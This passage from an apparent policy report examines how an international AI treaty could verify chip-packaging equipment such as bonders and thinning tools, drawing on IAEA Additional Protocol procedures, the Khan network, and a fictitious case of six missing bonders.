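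Hwatsing's revenue from thinning and related tools rose from zero in 2023 to 31 million yuan in 2024 and 121 million in 2025. The company estimates that the Chinese market for thinning tools was worth about 3 billion yuan in 2025, which would give it a share of 4 per cent at most. It ranks itself third in China, behind Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu. If its estimate and ranking are right, the two Japanese companies probably still supply most of the market.

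That could change quickly, because Hwatsing has room to build about 72 thinning tools a year. Its order book implies a price of at most 15.5 million yuan (about $2.2 million) each, so 72 would be worth up to 1.1 billion yuan, more than a fifth of the 5 billion yuan Hwatsing expects the Chinese market to reach in 2026. Hwatsing was trying to show that demand justified a new factory, but the exchange also required its sponsoring broker to check the answers. The filing is therefore better evidence for shipments and orders than for market rank or performance.

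Piotech (拓荆科技) makes hybrid bonders. The summary of its 2025 annual report (拓荆科技, 2026) lists machines that join whole wafers and one, the Pleione 300, that places single dies on a wafer. Piotech markets the Pleione for HBM, but it writes that it expects memory makers to adopt hybrid bonding, so much of that market lies in the future. Piotech acknowledges that EV Group and Tokyo Electron hold most of the world market for wafer-level bonding equipment.

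The Chinese broker Donghai Securities (东海证券, 2026) puts Piotech's sales of bonding and related equipment at 96 million yuan in 2024, up about 49 per cent. At two million dollars a machine, that is about seven machines. The broker also reports repeat orders, which suggests that some customers were satisfied with their first machines.

PrecisioNext makes the Loong series of thermocompression bonders. In May 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) cited a Chinese trade outlet's view that Loong was China's only contender and was unproven in mass production. That October, a company announcement carried by Photonics Online (2025) introduced a new model for HBM and CoWoS and claimed that the company had made prototypes for more than ten customers. Another company announcement, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough*, describes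 test samples of CoWoS packaging for Chinese AI chips.

| Company | Tools | Best evidence of use | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwatsing | Grinders and polishers | More than 20 thinning tools shipped by June 2026, by its own count | How many of them thin memory for AI |
| Piotech | Hybrid bonders | 96 million yuan of bonding-related sales in 2024, by a broker's count | Volume use for HBM |
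| PrecisioNext | Thermocompression bonders | Prototypes for more than ten customers by October 2025, by its own count | Mass production of HBM |

A toolmaker can prove its bonder in HBM production only if a customer is making HBM in volume, and accounts differ on whether any Chinese company is. TrendForce relayed a report that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, began mass production of HBM2, an older generation, in late 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, wrote in 2026 that CXMT had not reached mass production of HBM. The two may define mass production differently. The committee also favours tighter controls, which gives it a reason to stress China's dependence on imports.

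Chinese toolmakers still rely on outside suppliers for some parts, though it is hard to tell which. Hwatsing plans to develop its own key parts and test Chinese replacements to avoid that dependence, but it does not list the parts it imports.

### What Annex I requires

Article 2.a.(iv) of the IAEA's model text requires a state to describe the "scale of operations" at each location engaged in an Annex I activity. The 15 activities range from assembling gas centrifuges to building hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material. The state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year.

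Goodman and Stern point out that the definition of every activity except building hot cells refers in part to an item in Annex II. A rotor tube therefore appears in one declaration when a company makes it and in another when a company exports it. The IAEA uses the manufacturing declarations to judge what a state's industry could produce, including when it plans inspections there.

The negotiators changed the list that the IAEA's secretariat first proposed. They dropped the production of several materials, including tritium and lithium-6, and added three activities related to reprocessing spent fuel. Governments would probably bargain over a packaging list in the same way. The draft below uses the categories from the illustrative export list.

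| Activity | What the state would declare for each location |
|---|---|
| Assembling thermocompression or die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Machines built, delivered at home, exported and in stock, by serial number |
| Making bonding heads or alignment units for these bonders | Units made and the companies that received them |
| Assembling wafer-to-wafer bonders, temporary bonding equipment, grinders or polishers | Yearly totals for each buyer, at home and abroad |
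| Refurbishing or upgrading a listed machine | Serial number, owner and new configuration |
| Stacking memory or mounting it beside processors | Listed machines installed, and stacks or packages made |

The first entry would give the verification body the production and domestic sales figures it needs to find missing machines. Hwatsing, for example, made 400 chipmaking tools of all kinds in 2025 and shipped 392, so an inspector could ask to see the other eight.

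Completed machines are a better measure of scale than factory capacity. Hwatsing rearranges its assembly workstations as orders change, and it told the stock exchange that it therefore has no capacity figure in the usual sense. Its estimate of 72 thinning tools a year depends on how it divides the factory floor. Sales figures can also lag behind use. Piotech builds some demonstration machines before it has a firm order and records revenue only after the customer has installed, tested and accepted the tool. The declaration should therefore count deliveries.

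The nuclear timetable would be too slow for bonders. If a plant received one on 1 January, the state could wait until 15 May of the following year to report it, more than sixteen months later, but one bonder could supply a hidden cluster within weeks. Domestic deliveries of bonders should follow the same schedule as exports, with notice given 30 days before the machine leaves the factory. Yearly reports would be enough for grinders.

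### Why a state might refuse

A manufacturing declaration would reveal more than an export declaration. It would show how many bonders a country can make without foreign help, which plants use them and how fast production is growing. China has pursued self-reliance in chipmaking since at least 2015, and it would worry even more than with export declarations that the information would guide new US controls. It would have good reason to refuse unless it trusted the verification body to keep the declarations secret.

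South Korea and Japan might also object to declaring domestic sales. SK hynix would not want Micron to learn how many bonders it had bought, and a government could argue that a sale between two of its own companies does not concern other countries. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol partly addresses the secrecy concern. It lets a state arrange "managed access", which limits what inspectors see to protect commercial information, as long as they can still do their work.

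Some of this information is already public. Hwatsing's filing gives its output, order book and expansion plans, because Chinese rules require companies to justify raising money. Declarations would therefore reveal less new information about listed companies than about private ones. But companies rarely publish the address of each machine, which inspectors would need most.

A state could also accept the duty to declare but leave a factory out of its declaration. Unlike an export, a domestic sale has a buyer and seller who answer to the same government, so there would be no second country's report to check it against. The best outside check would be on imported parts. If Austria reported sending 40 alignment units to a Chinese toolmaker that declared only 20 bonders, the verification body could ask about the rest. This check would weaken as Chinese companies learned to make the parts themselves,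 so a treaty would benefit from starting the declarations early.

### Whether controls speed up domestic toolmaking

Critics of export controls argue that refusing to sell a tool gives the buyer's country a reason to make its own. If they are right, controls would make the verification body rely more on the Chinese government's own reports.

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix had been evaluating etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC for their plants in China, as a hedge against tighter US controls. Its sources said the tests began about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them import US tools. Both companies deny testing AMEC equipment for use in China. The version in Gulf Times adds that the trials give AMEC a chance to prove itself to leading chipmakers, which new toolmakers rarely get while established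 suppliers are available.

The House Select Committee draws the opposite conclusion from lithography, arguing that early, countrywide controls slow domestic development. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The committee also argues that partial controls leave buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales of older, deep-ultraviolet machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. But EUV machines are unusually hard to build, so success in blocking them is weak evidence that China could not replace a foreign bonder.

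Thinning tools are a more relevant case. US rules leave most sales of grinders to China unrestricted, and Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu lead that market. Even so, Hwatsing went from its first customer approvals in 2023 to dozens of orders in 2026. A ban on these tools cannot explain that growth. Government policy, rising demand for memory and fear of a later ban probably explain much of it. Controls may well speed up domestic toolmaking, but they are only one of its causes.

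Reporting without refusal should have a much smaller effect, because a Chinese memory maker could still buy the best foreign machine. It might still buy at home to keep its purchase secret, or because it expected reporting to lead to restrictions, as Samsung and SK hynix reportedly feared with their US tools. An Annex I equivalent would remove much of the first incentive, since the Chinese bonder would also be declared. The strength of the second would depend on whether supplier governments kept their reports separate from licensing decisions for long enough to earn buyers' trust.

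### Building the starting inventory

Without a list of existing bonders, an inspector who found an unfamiliar one could not tell whether its owner had bought it lawfully years earlier or obtained it in breach of the treaty. The operator of a hidden plant could therefore claim that any machine was old.

Nuclear safeguards begin with a similar list, which the IAEA checks against operating records and samples. In 1992 these checks showed that North Korea had probably separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Inspectors can learn something about a reactor's history from a sample of its spent fuel, but a bonder that has been moved leaves no similar physical evidence of where it went.

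The toolmakers' sales records are the best place to start. ASMPT advertises more than 500 thermocompression bonders in mass production worldwide, so it evidently keeps count of its machines. That number is surprisingly high for a company that earned 5.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue from HBM bonders, so many of the machines probably package processors instead. In one order notice, ASMPT announced that it had sold eight bonders for desktop and data-centre processors. An inventory based only on sales to memory makers would therefore miss many bonders that might be able to stack memory.

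The notice gives the number of machines but describes the buyer only as a leading chip manufacturer. The company's internal records would have to supply the name, and the inventory could then proceed in four steps:

1. Each toolmaker gives its government the serial number, configuration, first buyer and delivery address of every listed machine it has sold or lent.
2. Each state asks the plants on its territory for a list of the listed machines they hold, including those in storage.
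3. The verification body matches the two lists by serial number.
4. Toolmakers search their repair, spare-parts and software records for the last known location of any machine that appears only on their own list.

If a machine is on the owner's list but not the maker's, it could be a domestic model or a rebuilt one, or the mismatch could be a clerical error. A machine only on the maker's list is more worrying. Its first owner may have scrapped it, or may have sold it to someone who wants to hide it from inspectors.

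Even a very good inventory would leave a serious gap. If it missed 5 per cent of ASMPT's 500 bonders, those 25 machines could stack the memory for 920,000 accelerators a year, in the middle case of the earlier estimate. If it missed 1 per cent, the five machines could still stack enough for 184,000. Some of the missing machines would be too old or too specialised to stack HBM, but if even one hidden bonder were unacceptable, a treaty could not rely on paper records alone.

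Sales records may also understate what an old machine can do. The House Select Committee cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs had improved older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. The inventory should therefore record each bonder's current configuration as well as its original one.

It would help if states gave owners a period, perhaps a year, to declare old machines without penalty. After that, holding an undeclared bonder would itself be a violation. This would give honest owners a reason to search their storerooms, and owners could no longer excuse a machine found later by saying it had been there all along. It would not persuade an owner who planned to break the treaty.

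The task grows every year. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026) relays a report that Samsung's roughly 50 hybrid bonders will start arriving around the end of 2026. The voluntary record-keeping described earlier would cover such deliveries.

### What exposed the Khan network

The best historical test case for covert trade is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, Khan and his foreign associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The IAEA did not learn of these sales through routine export reports.

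| Buyer | Main transfers | Why official reports did not show them | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge designs and parts, from 1987 | No scheme for reporting nuclear equipment existed until 1993, and the later one was voluntary | An opposition group's disclosure of the Natanz plant in 2002, then IAEA inspections |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges, by the later account of Pakistan's president | Pakistan had no duty to report its exports | Intelligence work and Pakistan's own investigation |
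| Libya | Complete centrifuges from 1997, then parts towards an order for 10,000 | Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had no Additional Protocol in force | Intelligence work, a cargo seized in October 2003 and Libya's own disclosure that December |

The case is only a partial test of binding reports, because most of the states involved had no duty to make them. Broader membership would have closed that legal gap, but some governments still would not have known what their companies were making. A Malaysian engineering company produced centrifuge parts for the Libyan order, and Malaysian police later concluded that the company had not known their purpose. Companies in Turkey supplied electrical equipment for the same order, apparently without their government's knowledge, although Turkey's Additional Protocol had been in force since 2001.

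People with inside knowledge did much more than trade records to expose the network. British and American intelligence agencies had sources close to it, and Libya handed over equipment and documents when it gave up its weapons programme. The IAEA used these to trace other suppliers, and in 2004 it set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade.

Khan's associates could divide a centrifuge into parts and have ordinary workshops make many of them, but a modern bonder needs precise optics, fast temperature control and specialised software, which only about a dozen companies can combine in a working machine. A covert buyer would therefore be more likely to look for a complete bonder, new or used, and toolmakers would have a better chance of noticing an unusual enquiry or service request.

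Inspectors would have less physical evidence to find of an undeclared packaging tool in use than of undeclared uranium enrichment. In Iran, IAEA inspectors collected particles of enriched uranium that contradicted what the government had told them. Stacking memory leaves no comparable trace, so an AI treaty would depend even more on employees, suppliers and member states' intelligence agencies. The treaty should protect employees who come forward and let the verification body receive information from all three sources.

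Declarations would become useful again once someone had exposed a hidden plant. The IAEA spent years working out who had supplied Libya and Iran, but if inspectors found a bonder with its serial numbers intact, they could look up its last declared owner at once and ask what other machines that owner had bought.

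## What the verification body could do with a discrepancy

If an importing state does not confirm a nuclear export, the IAEA can ask for an explanation and sometimes visit the place where the equipment should be. The Additional Protocol sets out these steps and limits each one. An AI treaty could copy most of the steps for packaging tools, but the nuclear rules on visits would not help much in finding a missing machine.

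### The IAEA's procedure

Article 4.a of the IAEA's model text forbids the agency to "mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state declares. Analysts still cross-check exports against imports on paper, as Goodman and Stern describe, but inspectors cannot work through the export reports and visit every buyer. Before they go to a place that received imported equipment, the IAEA needs a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency to resolve. It can then take these steps:

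1. Under Article 2.c, it asks the state to expand on or clarify its declaration. The protocol sets no deadline for the answer.
2. Under Article 4.d, it gives the state a chance to resolve the question before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It may not draw any conclusion until the state has had this chance.
3. Under Article 5.b, inspectors may visit a location that the importing state named when it confirmed the import. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, and the state may send officials along. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in other ways.
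4. Under Article 7, the state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the restrictions may not prevent inspectors from resolving the question.
5. Under Article 10, the IAEA tells the state within 60 days what its inspectors did. It reports the results within 30 days of establishing them.

Inspectors' access under Article 5.b depends on the importing state's answer. If that state replies that the equipment never arrived, it has named no location, and the exporter's report does not by itself give inspectors a right to visit the address it lists. Article 5.c lets the IAEA choose a location itself, but at first inspectors may only take environmental samples there, such as dust that might contain uranium. They may look around only if the samples do not resolve the question.

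Environmental sampling would reveal nothing about a bonder, so a treaty on packaging tools would need its own version of Article 5.c that let inspectors look for the machine itself at an address the verification body chose.

### Six missing bonders

In this fictitious case, Ruritania reports exporting 40 thermocompression bonders to Northgate Memory in Exportania on 12 February 2031. The two governments take all the time the nuclear deadlines allow. They are assumed to take about 30 days to answer letters for which the protocol sets no deadline.

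| Date in 2031 | Step | Result | Bonders unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Ruritania files its report; the verification body asks Exportania to confirm | Exportania has 60 days to reply | – |
| 29 July | Exportania replies | It confirms 34 machines and enters "not received" for six | 6 |
| 5 August | The body asks both governments for clarification (2.c) | They search their records | 6 |
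| 4 September | Both governments reply | Ruritania's toolmaker had kept two machines back for repair but reported the whole order | 4 |
| 11 September | The body describes the remaining inconsistency and invites an explanation (4.d) | Exportania questions the leasing company that owns the machines | 4 |
| 10 October | Exportania replies | It confirms that the four machines arrived and names a packaging plant in another city | 4 |
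| 13 October | The body gives notice of a visit (5.b) | The plant prepares for inspectors | 4 |
| 14 October | Inspectors visit the plant | They find three of the machines, and the delivery papers list only three | 1 |
| 13 December | Deadline for telling Exportania what the inspectors did (10) | One machine remains unexplained | 1 |

The procedure works fairly well on the first five bonders. Two were a reporting error, and three were at an undeclared address. But the visit to the plant takes place eight months after the shipment. If the sixth bonder had started work on 20 March, it could have stacked the memory for about 21,000 accelerators by the time of the visit, at the middle-case rate used earlier.

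Under the faster schedule suggested for packaging tools, Exportania would have to report each installation within 30 days without being asked. The six machines would then show up as missing by 19 April. If the treaty also combined the two letters and allowed ten days for a reply, inspectors could reach the plant around 2 May. The sixth bonder could still have supplied about 4,300 accelerators by then, so the body would sometimes have to use the exception in Article 4.d and request access at once.

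The case also depends on Exportania answering honestly. If it had falsely confirmed all 40 machines, the records would have matched, and inspectors would have had no grounds for a visit unless other information cast doubt on the records. An AI treaty could close this gap with random visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for chips, where inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample from manufacture to destruction.

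If inspectors checked 30 of 200 bonders at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one missing machine if six were missing, but only a 15 per cent chance if one were. Because one hidden bonder is enough to matter, random visits would mainly deter governments from signing false confirmations. Such visits would also require the drafters to drop or rewrite Article 4.a.

### What inspectors could see at a packaging plant

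At a location that received imported equipment, the protocol lets inspectors look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, and examine relevant production and shipping records. Other methods need the Board's agreement. Radiation detectors would be useless at a packaging plant, so inspectors would have to rely on what they could see and read.

Inspectors could compare the serial numbers on the bonder and its heads with the declaration, and see whether the machine was running and whether it was stacking memory. The finished product may be even easier to recognise. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies on an earlier version of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, notes that current AI chips are distinguished by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Shipping records would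 show how many memory wafers the plant had received and how many stacks it had sent out.

A visit would reveal much less about the past. With a day's notice, a plant could switch a bonder from AI memory to networking chips. The plant writes its own production records, and an empty space on the floor does not show where a machine went. Inspectors might also find every machine in place without learning where the finished stacks had gone.

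Environmental samples can preserve evidence for years, but even physical evidence does not guarantee an answer. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, which its inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020, and in 2025 it was still seeking explanations from Iran.

Managed access would probably cause few problems on these visits. A plant could cover the screens that show its bonding temperatures and pressures, and inspectors could still read the serial number and watch the product come out. The state can tell the verification body in advance which areas need protecting. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns computing hardware much less sensitive than declarations of how it is used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register of bonders is closer to a declaration of ownership,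 though it would still interest competitors.

### If one machine stays missing

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and partial penalties. For the missing bonder, a focused investigation could mean recounting every listed machine in Exportania. The IAEA sometimes has a nuclear plant's inventory re-established for similar reasons, which is slow and expensive.

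The more severe responses would suit a missing bonder less well. Shutting down known data centres would not stop a hidden one. Pausing bonder deliveries to Exportania would be better targeted, but it would turn a duty to report into a power to block sales, a power that supplier states would have joined the scheme to avoid. Partial penalties have a clearer use, because without them a government could lose one bonder a year and offer a plausible excuse each time.

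The verification body would probably have to leave penalties to governments. The IAEA investigates and reports but cannot punish, so enforcement depends on the UN Security Council and the major powers (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The OPCW has the same weakness. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

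Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, this problem would arise earlier, at the inspection stage. The treaty's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes advanced-packaging equipment, so its rules would cover a missing bonder. But the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections (visits to suspect sites) by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own plants. The treaty partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence to check compliance.

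### What gives nuclear export reports their force

The IAEA has several other ways to find out what a state is doing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear plants list all their nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA combines these lists with its own measurements to calculate whether any material is missing. If an export report shows new equipment going to a plant, inspectors may already know how much uranium the plant holds and how the plant uses it.

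The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Routine inspections check the plants' figures, and environmental sampling can reveal undeclared work.

Even so, the IAEA is slow to conclude that a state has no hidden nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it concluded this only for declared material. In June 2026, the European Union (2026) also put the number of states with the conclusion covering all material at 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished.

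Other countries' export reports cannot replace cooperation from the state being examined. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not rule out the diversion of declared material (IAEA 2026). Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

The table shows what might play the same parts for AI chips.

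| Nuclear measure | Possible counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for nuclear material | Counts of processors, memory wafers, stacks and finished chips; checks on how data centres use their chips | States must declare the plants, and some methods for checking chip use do not exist yet |
| Routine inspections | Inspectors and cameras at chip plants, packaging plants and data centres | Companies must admit inspectors to some of their most secret sites |
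| Environmental sampling | No close equivalent; reports from employees, intelligence and satellite images fill part of the gap | A small, loyal staff can keep a secret, and a small data centre is easy to disguise |

For chip production, Scher and Thiergart suggest that firms document each time they transfer or store components. Inspectors would then audit the inventories of chip plants, interview employees and watch production through cameras. The same measures in packaging would help catch a declared plant that made extra stacks on its own bonders, which no export report could reveal.

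Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting" for data centres. Sensors would measure the chips' power use, and analysts would check whether the declared work explained it. If a company said it was running a small model but its chips drew far more power than the model needed, the extra power use could be a sign of hidden work. The measurements are imprecise, and the technology needs a lot of research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

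Without any of these measures, the verification body would still learn from export reports which buyers had received foreign bonders. It could use the reports to question governments and to direct intelligence agencies to particular addresses. But it could not tell what the machines had produced or where the chips had gone, so it could not say whether a state was complying. Baker and colleagues similarly treat information from data-centre suppliers only as a supplement to stronger methods, and bonders are even further removed from the use of AI.

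### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

A bonder is a physical machine with a serial number, installed in a building, so a common objection to an "IAEA for AI" does not apply to it. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the objection, which is that AI is intangible and therefore hard to safeguard in the way inspectors safeguard uranium. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" mostly have software and models in mind, and the objection is a serious problem for any treaty that tries to control trained models, since anyone who obtains one can copy it.

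In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue more broadly that AI is useful in far more fields than nuclear technology and has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, and the few companies that dominate chipmaking may not dominate it for long. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

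Equipment declarations will lose value as China builds more of its own bonders. Better algorithms would at first make each hidden bonder more dangerous, because a country could break the treaty with a smaller cluster. Eventually they could make any limit on chips impractical. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot permanently prevent a given AI capability from spreading, and see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

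The smuggling argument is weaker for bonders because there are far fewer of them than chips and they are harder to run without the maker's help. Horowitz and Kahn also direct much of their criticism at export cartels, which fail once buyers can buy elsewhere. A reporting scheme can still work after a new supplier enters the market if that supplier's government also reports.

They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes it harder to decide how many missing tools should cause alarm. A treaty can set a number, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for chips, but the number depends on a political judgement about risk and would have to change as AI improved.

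Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that governments built nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the danger, whereas how AI might cause a catastrophe is less clear. If governments do not agree that hidden AI clusters are dangerous, they have no reason to track bonders, however the system is designed. Afina and Lewis (2023) add in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that comparing AI to nuclear weapons as an existential threat distorts the debate about regulation. That criticism concerns how people argue for controls and has little bearing on whether two governments' shipping records can be compared.

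Krawec avoids the general argument and assesses 24 IAEA tools one by one. Each assessment considers how hard the tool would be to build, whether it needs several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three tools in detail:

- A database of public information rates as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements and research papers twice a day, and analysts check the results. Krawec's version for AI would include shipping information on computing hardware.
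- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. In this version AI companies, not states, would publish more about their models.
- Detailed inventories of data-centre hardware rate low, because no international body exists that could require them.

The rating is low more because no verification body exists than because the idea is flawed. Declarations of bonder exports would probably get the same rating today, and a treaty that created such a body would remove the main reason for it. The public database could help sooner, because it could collect toolmakers' order notices and stock-exchange filings, such as those of ASMPT and Hwatsing, without any government's permission. It would miss sales that neither party announced.

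### Proposals that would use export data

Several recent proposals would use trade information as an early warning and reserve inspections for suspicious cases. For exported AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest first using signal delays to help locate a chip, then arranging a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. A verification body could adapt the video inspection for bonders by asking a plant to show a machine and its serial number on a live call. This would be cheaper than a visit but easier to fake.

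In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published a plan for an organisation called the "Global AI Monitoring Network". Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed the plan after a two-day research event. The network would collect semiconductor export data, power grid data, cloud usage patterns, and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit a site if the network found an anomaly or a member state asked them to, and they would also make routine visits to the most important facilities.

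The plan draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Under bilateral treaties, countries inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. These patterns support giving the work to an international body but do not show that such bodies catch more violations.

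Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see limits to the comparison. Inspectors would have to judge whether a computing cluster was doing something dangerous, which is harder than identifying a banned chemical. AI companies pay several times what an international inspector earns, and AI changes too fast for fixed inspection rules. Bonder inspections would avoid much of this. An inspector would only need to identify a machine and what it makes, and could come from the chip-packaging industry.

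The plan's most unusual feature is an automatic right to inspect. Governments rarely demand a challenge inspection of a country that has a powerful ally, so certain anomalies would trigger one without any state making an accusation. If any mismatch between import and export records for bonders were enough, clerical errors would probably cause most of the inspections. A better trigger would be a serial number that neither government could account for within, say, ten days of being asked. In the case of the six bonders, a quick check by Ruritania would have accounted for the two machines still at the factory, and inspectors would have looked only for the other four.
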